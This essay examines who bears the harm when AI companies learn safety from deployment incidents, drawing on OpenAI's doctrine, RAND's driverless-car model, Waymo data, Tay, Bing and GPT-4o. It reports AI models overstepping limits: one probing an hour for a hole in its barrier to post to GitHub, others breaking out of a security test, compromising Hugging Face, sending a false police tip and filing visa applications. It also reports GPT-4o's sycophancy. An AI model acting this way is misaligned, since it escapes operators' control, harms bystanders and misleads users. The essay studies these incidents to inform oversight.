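# Who bears the harm when AI safety is learned from real deployment incidents

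## How AI companies learn from failures after release

Learning from deployment means improving an AI system's safety by releasing it, observing its failures in use and correcting them. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version "iterative deployment". The practice suits language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, because nobody can list in advance everything such a program might do. Its behavior depends on what people type, which tools they connect to it and how long they leave it running. Developers do test systems before release, and OpenAI spent more than six months on GPT-4 between the end of training and the public release. But OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". The failures that testing misses appear when people use the system or when it affects people who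 never chose to use it.

### One turn of the cycle

The cycle begins when a company releases a product, people use it and it fails in some way. Once the failure is detected, the company diagnoses it, patches it and makes the next release. "Patch" here means any change a company makes in response to a failure, from adding a one-line rule to withdrawing the product.

Companies seldom release a system all at once. In a staged release, a company opens access in steps, each depending on what it learned from the one before. OpenAI reports in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) that it started GPT-3 as a private beta, limited how much customers could generate, and reviewed what they meant to use it for. A company can also start with internal deployment, in which its own staff use the system before the public does, or without a public release at all.

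*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a full cycle of failure, repair and renewed use. Staff had limited, monitored access to a new model that could work on a problem alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused access after the model took unauthorized actions of kinds that existing tests did not cover. Engineers found that OpenAI's models got worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer, and that safeguards which approved or blocked one action at a time could not show where a series of acceptable-looking actions was heading. They trained the model to remember its instructions, added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it, and gave users a better view of the work in progress. When they replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the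 misses to be low in severity and resumed limited access.

The conditions in that case were unusually favorable because the users were the company's own people and someone who could switch the model off was watching. Even so, the evidence that the fix worked is modest. It consists of a replay that does not reproduce the same behavior every time and several weeks in which OpenAI observed no serious circumvention. A public product has far more users, they are outside the company, and a rollback takes away something they may depend on.

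Failures can also go undetected for a long time, doing harm that no one learns from. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models broke out of a security test that summer, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

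### How a failure reaches the company

The cheapest way for a company to learn of failures is through users' ratings. ChatGPT users can flag an answer as wrong, and in 2023 OpenAI named those flags as a main source of data for improving accuracy. Companies also use automated classifiers, which are programs that score text for particular kinds of content. By 2022 OpenAI had built its own for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. Some failures reach companies through complaints or reports from outside specialists, who are sometimes paid for the faults they find. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), from the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that recent incidents have also become public through independent researchers, government evaluators and companies that AI agents had broken into. Companies also learn of failures from the press, courts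 and regulators, usually after someone has been hurt.

These routes pick up different failures. A rating records what the user noticed and disliked, so it works badly for failures that users enjoy, such as the standard example, GPT-4o's flattery in 2025. It works even worse for bystanders, people affected by an AI system they did not choose to use. The Philadelphia police, for example, had no way to rate the system's output. A bystander has to find out that an AI system was involved, work out whose it was, and then reach the company through a complaint, publicity or a lawsuit. For this reason, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, advises developers to set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents.

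### What the company does with it

A rollback or a pause is fast and blunt, since the company restores the old version or shuts off access while it works out what happened. Filters block certain requests or answers without changing the underlying model. New rules change the model's standing instructions or what customers may do. Retraining changes the model itself and takes longer. Some patches are ordinary product features. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, for example, describes "quiet hours" that parents can set for ChatGPT and alerts they can receive about possible self-harm.

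A safety measure can target the wrong problem. OpenAI at first feared that propagandists would use GPT-3 to write long misleading articles, so it capped the length of the output. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the bigger danger. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that using failures to find the underlying problem can work, but that patching "the marginal issue over and over" leaves the company sitting on a time bomb.

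Companies use the word "learning" for activities that place quite different demands on the people involved. One is training on ordinary use, which doesn't require anyone to be harmed. OpenAI, for example, improves ChatGPT by training it further on users' conversations. OpenAI credited user feedback when it reported that GPT-4 was 40 percent more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, but GPT-4 was also a new and more capable model, so it is unclear from this figure how much the feedback contributed.

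When an AI company patches a product after an incident, it is learning from something that has already gone wrong. The patch may protect only that product's users, and only while it stays in place.

A company can go further by building a new test from an incident. OpenAI calls these tests "incident-derived evaluations" and reports that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in actual use. A company can run such a test on every later model before release, and if it publishes the test, so can its competitors. Anyone who defends a harm on the ground that the industry learned from it needs to point to this kind of learning, because models would have learned to give better answers from ordinary chat logs anyway.

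### Incidents, near misses, misuse and malfunction

An incident is an event in which a deployed AI system causes or contributes to harm. A near miss is a failure that could have caused harm but did not. A company can learn the same lesson from a near miss as from an incident, without anyone being harmed.

Organizations that track AI failures define "incident" differently. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses the term only for events that lead to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* calls events that could plausibly lead to such harm "hazards", and Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, include near misses among them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*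 (2025) counts both harm events and near misses as incidents, and adds that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog, accepts any "alleged harm or near harm event", but Atherton and McGregor (2026) warn in its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, which uses that wording, that the database does not adjudicate every claim. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside is affected.

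The number of incidents a company reports depends on how it defines an incident, so a low count may only reflect a narrow definition. Between May and August 2026, a model under test at Anthropic was unable to load a practice form and filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the real State Department website. The department processed none of them and found that its systems had not been compromised. Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident in the American sense. It is arguably only a hazard under the OECD's wording, and it is a near miss if the test is whether anyone was harmed.

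In misuse, a person uses an AI system to cause harm, while in malfunction the system does something that neither its maker nor its user wanted. In its 2025 statement of principles, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI distinguishes "human misuse" from "misaligned AI" and adds a third category for disruption to society at large. NIST, NSA and CISA draw a similar distinction. If an attacker plants hidden instructions in text that an agent reads, the agencies do not count the agent's resulting actions as the primary cause of a control incident.

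Who is responsible for a failure depends partly on whether it was misuse or a malfunction. Misuse involves a wrongdoer other than the company, and the obvious fixes are bans and filters, whereas a malfunction involves no such person and the model itself needs work. Many cases fit neither category well. Someone in distress who relies on a chatbot for advice breaks no rule, and the chatbot may be giving exactly the agreeable answers that its training rewarded. Perset and Aranda explain that the OECD's category of "use" includes unintentional misuse, which would cover some of these people but would also label them misusers.

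### The stated doctrine

In 2019 OpenAI held back GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, for fear of malicious use. By 2022 it favored early release, writing in *Lessons learned* that deployment had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone". As evidence, it listed kinds of misuse it had not expected. The company had prepared for political disinformation, but it then stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

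That is decent evidence that forecasts of misuse were poor. It is weaker evidence of how much misuse of each kind there was, since propagandists try to hide and spammers mostly don't. The paper acknowledges this gap and asks what kinds of incident might still be going undetected. It is also more modest than later versions of the doctrine suggest. It admits that responses were slow where there was no clear policy, says that the approach might not suit every developer or system, and notes that what is useful to a user may be bad for society.

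In its 2023 statement, OpenAI also argued that gradual release gives society time to adjust, and that the people whom AI affects should have real influence over its development. In its 2025 text, OpenAI said it now expected a continuous series of gradually more useful systems, not a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). It reasoned that a sudden jump would make it sensible to treat today's weak systems with outsized caution, as practice, but that with gradual progress, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

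The sentence applies only if the continuous picture is right, a condition that people who quote it tend to leave out. OpenAI also said that some future risks might become unacceptable even relative to the benefits, in which case it might restrict a model to trusted users or controlled settings. Its *Preparedness Framework*, revised in the same year, rules out deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently minimized the associated risks.

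Those limits began to matter more during 2026. In July, OpenAI still saw its internal failures as confirming the case for iterative deployment, arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior. In August, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By late September, it was arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run at the frontier. OpenAI still wants to learn from how its models are used, but for its strongest models it now also wants part of the safety argument written down before anyone uses them.

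Anthropic and Google DeepMind more clearly share OpenAI's practice of learning from released models than its claim that release helps. Both publish frontier safety policies, which set out what a developer will do as its models become more dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists, among the elements such policies share, timelines for testing that can extend past deployment. A company could promise to keep testing after release and still regard release as a regrettable risk, so such a promise does not commit either company to OpenAI's claim. In October 2026, Anthropic published its models' unintended actions and itself reported the visa applications to the government. This fits the learning cycle well, but it does not show that Anthropic shares OpenAI's view, and there is even less evidence about Google DeepMind's.

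### The parties

For any given failure, early users are those who use the system before the company fixes it, and later users are those who use it afterwards. The same person can be both. Someone who joined ChatGPT last month is a later user for the faults OpenAI fixed in 2023 and an early user for every fault nobody has found yet. Early users are exposed to the failure, but they also get the product sooner.

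Bystanders harmed by AI may get nothing in return. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal tests during which the company's models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face was not being offered a product and had no terms of service to accept.

An AI company gains revenue, data and a safer next model from a release, but it also faces lawsuits and bad press when the model fails. It therefore has reason both to study failures closely and to keep quiet about them. Hoefer points out that a candid report on what went wrong, and on when the engineers knew, is as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. Rivals can also use published lessons for free. Competition puts pressure on the timing of releases too, and as early as 2023 OpenAI was calling for global governance so that "no one cuts corners to get ahead".

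The person affected when a failure first appears may lose money, health, reputation or time, while most of the benefit from the lesson goes to later users and the company that sells to them. How often are the people harmed also among those who benefit later, and what is owed to those who are only harmed?

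## The argument for learning from deployment, premise by premise

AI companies have mostly defended learning from deployment piecemeal, in blog posts and speeches. Put together, their argument has five premises:

1. Testing before release cannot find every failure.
2. Release in steps brings the remaining failures to light.
3. The developer uses what it finds to reduce later harm.
4. The harm in the meantime is smaller than the harm avoided later and the benefits gained.
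5. No cheaper route gives the same knowledge.

A company could defend a release without these premises by arguing that the product is useful, but it could not then cite what it learns from incidents as a reason to accept the harm.

### The control dilemma and "trial without error"

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem, the control dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a new technology cheaply, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, businesses and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

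Learning from deployment is an attempt to escape the dilemma by getting the knowledge early, while systems are weak and few people rely on them. Collingridge's own advice was partly similar. He doubted that better forecasting would help, and wanted decision-makers to favor options whose faults would show up quickly and be easy to correct. A small trial fits that advice much better than a launch to hundreds of millions of people, because a product that popular is hard to withdraw.

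Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, made the more combative case in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He attacked "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything new until someone has proved it safe. Wildavsky argued that people discover most dangers by trying things, so a ban on risky trials also blocks the discovery of risks and of safer replacements. It also leaves existing dangers in place, and nobody counts those against the ban. He preferred running many small trials and learning from their small errors to trying to foresee everything.

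The philosopher Robert Goodin, writing about nuclear power, had argued that trial and error is appropriate only where errors will be small and people can recognize and correct them at once. Wildavsky thought that applying these conditions strictly would have ruled out much of what has made people safer. Much of the disagreement about releasing AI systems is about whether those systems meet Goodin's conditions.

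### Testing before release cannot find every failure

Simple arithmetic supports this premise for rare failures. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. At that rate, 250 million miles would bring three deaths on average, and the chance of seeing none would be about 5 percent. A developer would therefore need about 250 million miles without a death to be 95 percent confident that its cars were no worse than human drivers, and far more to show that they were slightly better. Kalra and Paddock estimated that the test fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to cover such distances.

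With language models, the problem is variety more than rarity. One of the failures that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model in 2026 began with conflicting instructions. Staff had told the model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the rules of the public contest it was working on asked for a post on GitHub. According to OpenAI, the model spent an hour finding a hole in the barrier around it and then posted to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they hit the barrier, so their record gave OpenAI little reason to expect the problem.

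However, OpenAI found this failure, which was new to it, during an internal evaluation, so it did not need the public to find it. The argument needs something close to "no reasonable test could have caught it", which is a much stronger claim than "our tests missed it". Otherwise a company could test less and then cite the resulting surprises as proof that testing has limits. Defenders can reply that there is always one more test to run, and that at some point further testing finds too little to justify the expense. That is true, but the company that wants to sell the product usually decides when it has reached that point.

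After OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called gradual iterative deployment the best way to address AI's safety problems, the philosopher Moti Mizrahi objected in *Don’t let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023) that releasing a product with known safety issues, however gradually, does nothing by itself to address them. A developer who knows that a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous advice might answer that it can still learn from use how often this happens, to whom and after what sort of conversation. But the developer already knows enough to warn people.

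### Release in steps brings the remaining failures to light

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-documented early attempt to release a language model in stages. In February the company published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It announced in May that it would release the rest in stages, according to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. It published the third version in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between stages left time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew.

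When OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, it listed what it had learned. Partners at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The second version scored 6.07, the third 6.72 and the largest 6.91, and the small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI's detector recognized about 95 percent of the largest version's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

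In March 2025, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2's release. OpenAI had just cited GPT-2 as its example of "outsized caution", which it attributed to its earlier expectation of a sudden jump to artificial general intelligence. Brundage, who had taken part in the 2019 decisions, said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He said none of the caution rested on expecting a sudden jump, and he worried that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep shipping unless someone produced overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

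The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage's account of how the release worked. In August of that year, OpenAI said it planned to publish the largest model within months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the previous version could change the plan, so the release was both staged and conditional. The record on motive is more mixed. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that if researchers succeeded in building artificial general intelligence, they would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating some. Rehearsal for more powerful systems was therefore part of the purpose, as OpenAI later said, though Clark's reasoning applies equally if progress is gradual.

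The harmless outcome doesn't settle whether the caution was sensible. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* points out that nobody knew in advance what the full model would do, and that releasing in steps let OpenAI test, while it could still stop, the theory that the model would do nothing much. But OpenAI published each version for download and could not recall it afterwards, so it could only withhold the next size up. Outsiders were also reproducing the model, in whole or in part, while OpenAI held it back.

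A more serious difficulty is that a developer learns little from one release about the next if the two are very different. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each changes little, and that some of OpenAI's new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones. The four versions of GPT-2 were similar programs of different sizes, but Mowshowitz lists GPT-3, GPT-4 and the first "reasoning" models among later releases that felt like jumps. A developer can respond to a jump by starting again with a handful of users, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. If it instead releases the new system immediately to everyone who used the old one, its earlier experience offers much less protection.

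### The developer uses what it finds to reduce later harm

OpenAI's tests built from its internal failures are a good example of applying a lesson. Sometimes, though, the right response is to take a system no further instead of fixing it. Mowshowitz accepts iterative deployment on the condition that a company uses it partly "to figure out when to stop". OpenAI's plan for GPT-2 met that condition as written, and in 2026 the company did stop, at least for a while, when it paused the long-running model. OpenAI has since said it will advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

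Release also makes stopping harder, which is another instance of Collingridge's dilemma. According to Mowshowitz, ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a surge of interest and spending across the industry, bring OpenAI more capital and attention, and help turn it into a product company. A company changed in this way has more to lose by withdrawing its product than it did before it learned anything from deployment. Its customers and potential plaintiffs push it to fix problems, but they push less consistently for a halt because many customers want the product.

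A lesson may also not carry over to the next version. The safety engineer Koopman (2025) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update to a driverless car, and every change in the conditions on the road, potentially invalidates the experience gained before it. Developers replace language models outright, often several times a year. The premise holds only if the lesson reaches the new model, through a test or training, and someone checks that it did.

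### The harm in the meantime is smaller than the benefits

Mizrahi's main argument compared AI with medicine. He imagined a drug company announcing that gradual iterative deployment was the best way to handle its drug's safety problems, and that people should start taking the drug now to get a feel for the future. He argued that nobody would accept this. A drug company has to show that its drug is safe and effective before general sale, using trials on volunteers who have given informed consent, and he argued that AI companies should carry the same burden of proof.

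The usual reply is that developers can withdraw software within days. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users less than a week after releasing it, and a rollback of an online service reaches every user at once. A drug maker has to trace stock through pharmacies and homes, and cannot recall a pill that someone has already swallowed. If errors can be corrected quickly, each one should do less harm, and it makes sense to require less proof of safety before release.

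But fast withdrawal helps only after someone notices the problem, and Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip its model had sent to the Philadelphia police. An update to a popular chatbot can also reach many millions of people in a day, whereas a drug trial might enroll a few thousand, so a few days of the update may add up to more exposure than a whole trial. The reply also does not apply to models that anyone can download, as GPT-2 showed.

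Trials are also better at producing knowledge. Researchers can compare patients who receive the new drug with similar patients who don't, which separates the drug's effects from illnesses that would have occurred anyway. A company that updates every user's chatbot at once has no such comparison, so when a user then comes to harm, it is hard to tell whether the update contributed. AI companies can compare versions on random groups of users, but they learn about harm this way only if they measure it as well as whether people like the product.

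Drug approval also causes harm, and Wildavsky's complaint applies here because patients who die waiting for a good drug do not appear in anyone's count of side effects. The case for early release depends on how bad things are without the new product, and it is much stronger when people are dying. A dying patient may have a lot to gain from an unproven drug, while most people who use a chatbot for email lose little if the next version arrives three months later.

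### No cheaper route gives the same knowledge

Much of what OpenAI learned from GPT-2 did not require anyone to fall for the model's propaganda first, although partners needed access to the model. The credibility ratings came from a survey, the propaganda from researchers who produced it on purpose, and the detection figures from work inside the company.

OpenAI has since developed a way to test a model before release using old conversations. The method cuts off a real conversation with an earlier model at some point and has the new model write the next reply. Reviewers can then look for bad behavior and estimate how common it will be after release. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 this way, all from users who had allowed their data to be used to improve its models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*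 reports that the method correctly predicted whether a behavior would become more or less common 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a forecast based on deliberately difficult prompts. These figures cover behaviors whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases.

Defenders of release can fairly point out that the method depends on conversations from earlier releases, which a company with a completely new kind of product doesn't have. The replay also stops after one reply, so it cannot show what the person would have done next. People may also use a more capable model in ways they never used the old one. The hardest case is an agent that acts on files and websites, because the developer has to simulate the response to every action. OpenAI's researchers present the method as a complement to other tests.

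Still, the method needs ordinary conversations, most of which harmed nobody. This narrows the premise considerably, because even if some kinds of knowledge may require widespread use, that does not make injuries necessary. A company that could have found a fault by replaying last month's chats also cannot say that only release would have revealed it.

### RAND's model of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest numerical test of the argument, because the harm and the benefit are measured in the same unit. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves asked whether regulators should allow driverless cars to be sold once they are slightly safer than the average human driver, or wait until they are nearly perfect.

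Their answer came from a simulation that they describe in Kalra and Groves (2017), *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. The user decides how much people will drive, how safe human-driven cars will become, when driverless cars arrive and how fast they spread, how much extra travel they encourage, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older ones can be upgraded. The model then gives the deaths in each year with and without driverless cars. Kalra and Groves ran it on 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents this pair:

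| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10 percent safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90 percent safer by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Time to reach 80 percent of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A simplified version of the calculation shows where the difference comes from. The lives saved in a year are roughly

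*deaths without driverless cars × driverless share of miles × fraction by which driverless cars are safer.*

Out of 37,000 deaths, cars that are 10 percent safer would prevent 185 if they had a 5 percent share of driving, while cars that are 90 percent safer would prevent nearly 27,000 if they had an 80 percent share. Early release therefore does little good in its first years, and its benefit comes from reaching the higher safety level and share sooner.

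If deaths without driverless cars stay at 37,000 a year, and adoption and safety rise in straight lines between the points in the table, early release saves about 780,000 lives by 2070 and late release about 400,000. Both totals are below RAND's, which allowed for growth in travel, but the ratio of early to late is almost the same. If the cars released in 2020 never improve, early release saves only about 90,000 lives, far fewer than late release. Under the same straight-line assumptions, early release saves more lives than late release only if the cars are at least 46 percent safer than human drivers by 2035 and stay that way.

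So the result depends heavily on improvement after release. RAND assumed that the more miles the cars drive, on different roads and in different weather, the faster their safety improves, and that small test fleets gather miles too slowly. The user supplies the rate of improvement, so the model does not test this assumption, and its 500 scenarios are not 500 pieces of evidence. In *The Enemy of Good*, the full study, Kalra and Groves report that waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long run under any conditions they explored. At best, it led to about as many deaths as deploying earlier, if safety improved rapidly without widespread deployment, which they thought implausible.

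The cars in the early scenario are also safer than human drivers from their first day on sale. If they began 10 percent worse, every early year would add deaths that later improvement would have to offset. Even a 10 percent safety advantage doesn't guarantee fewer deaths in the short run. If people who switch to these cars then travel 15 percent further, deaths rise by about 3.5 percent. RAND found that early release saved more lives in the near term in most scenarios, but not all. Kalra also noted that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety, and that a backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry. She thought the right time to release the cars was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

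RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. It said that neither he nor the companies influenced the study, which was peer reviewed and funded by RAND's supporters and RAND's own income. The tie is a reason to look hard at the assumptions that favor early release, though anyone can easily check the arithmetic.

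### Driverless cars since 2017

Waymo, which grew out of that Google project, now has by far the largest public record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. It reports 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, 82 percent fewer causing any injury (a difference of 841 crashes), and 93 percent fewer injuring pedestrians. Waymo considers the distance too short to judge deaths separately.

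The company made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require, and outsiders can download the data. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the crash narratives and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles through the end of 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. They had to rely on Waymo for the mileage. They also found that nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which lowers the number of people who could have been hurt.

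On this evidence, Waymo's cars are much safer than the average driver where they operate, and far above RAND's 10 percent threshold. They seem to have been well above it early on. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) covered only 7.1 million miles, and Teoh and colleagues give the reduction it found as 55 percent.

This history counts against the claim that large safety gains require widespread deployment. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and Waymo's entire driverless record is less than a hundredth of one percent of that. Its cars became much safer than human drivers before they were widely used, with the help of supervised test driving and simulation. That is close to the condition RAND called implausible. The comparison isn't exact, because RAND modeled cars that anyone could buy and drive across the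 country, whereas Waymo runs a managed fleet in a few cities without much snow, and remote staff can advise a car in difficulty. Waymo's published safety comparison also leaves out freeways.

It is harder to tell whether more miles brought more safety. Teoh and colleagues' figures show Waymo's crash rate falling by about a third between 2023 and 2024, but they include only 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, so chance could explain the fall. Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes at 170 million miles, and the figure was the same at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and at 271 million. The reduction in serious crashes rose slightly, from 92 to 94 and then 95 percent. Waymo was entering new cities over this period, which may have hidden some improvement, and maintaining its safety record in unfamiliar places is itself an achievement. But the totals do not show the steady gain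 from extra miles that RAND's scenario relied on.

The record also comes from Waymo, the company that did best. Uber and General Motors' Cruise both ended their driverless programs after crashes that badly hurt or killed a pedestrian, and Waymo's competitors publish few or no mileage figures. A fair account of the harm done in developing the technology would include the failed programs. Overall, the evidence supports small, closely measured releases of cars that are already much safer than human drivers. It offers less support for selling barely safer cars to everyone and counting on use to improve them.

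Chatbots lack most of what makes this judgment possible. They have no agreed unit of use equivalent to a mile, no matching record of what happens to similar people who don't use them, and no common measure for comparing an hour saved at work with a mental health crisis made worse. RAND could at least run a calculation, but someone who says that the benefits of releasing a chatbot outweigh the harms is guessing.

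Even a correct calculation combines people in very different positions. In the straight-line version of RAND's early scenario, more than nine-tenths of the lives saved by 2070 are saved after 2035, when the cars have finished improving, while people on the road in the first few years share it with the least safe cars. The gains are also uneven within a single year. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40 percent less often, so drivers in front of a Waymo have gained more than drivers behind one.

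A net figure can also hide deaths. Suppose that 100 people would have died in a year with human drivers, and that 90 die with driverless cars, a net saving of ten lives. The driverless cars may have saved 40 of those 100 people and caused the deaths of 30 other people who would have lived if the cars had stayed off the road.

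## Chatbot failures and the fixes that followed

Nobody has counted the lives saved and lost because of chatbots, as RAND did for cars. The evidence on how well chatbot companies learn comes instead from individual failures, most of which hurt the user. In each case, it matters who was harmed, how the company found out, how long it took to change anything, what it changed, and whether the failure came back.

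In two early cases, Microsoft withdrew or restricted a chatbot after it failed in public use. In March 2016, after user studies and stress tests, the company put Tay, a chatbot meant to entertain 18- to 24-year-olds, on Twitter. Within 24 hours a group of users had found a way to make it post abuse. Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times by the time Microsoft suspended the account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. In *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologized for a "critical oversight" and argued that nobody could fully predict misuse "without learning from mistakes". A few days later it put Tay back online by accident, and Tay misbehaved again. In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited preview. After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71 percent of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up,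 but that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke replies in a tone Microsoft hadn't intended. It added that such work "can't be done solely in the lab". Days later Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 chats a day. Users protested, and the following week Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* reported that the limits had already risen to six turns and 60 chats.

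### GPT-4o's flattery

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily, a fault researchers call sycophancy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

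The problem came from the training process, in which OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. These ratings can favor agreeable answers. This signal and several other changes had each looked like an improvement on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

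Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers, however, said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI's research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. The company therefore had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results. It released the new version, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

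The user trial was poorly suited to catching this problem. It recorded ratings, preferences and patterns of use. Because OpenAI had just trained the model partly on ratings, a good result was close to guaranteed and added little to what the training scores already showed. Only the testers had evidence that did not depend on users' approval.

OpenAI began the release on a Thursday, completed it on Friday, and spent the next two days watching early use and feedback. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI described the danger to users but did not report how many people were hurt, and it would be very hard to find out how many acted on bad advice that weekend.

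OpenAI promised to treat behavioral faults, including unreliability and deception, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgment. It also promised tests for sycophancy, a possible trial phase for volunteers, and announcements of even subtle updates. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary that shares its title with OpenAI's account, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared that account to a good engineering report on a service outage. He thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over its testers.

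Outsiders can check only some of these promises. OpenAI reported less sycophancy in GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default that August. In October, it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. The promise to block launches is harder to verify because outsiders rarely hear when a company decides against a launch.

The rollback also fixed less than it seemed to, because it restored an earlier GPT-4o that had a milder form of the same weakness. OpenAI acknowledged in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The April update had made this weakness bad enough to be widely noticed, and the milder form stayed in use for months after the rollback.

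### Character.AI and its teenage users

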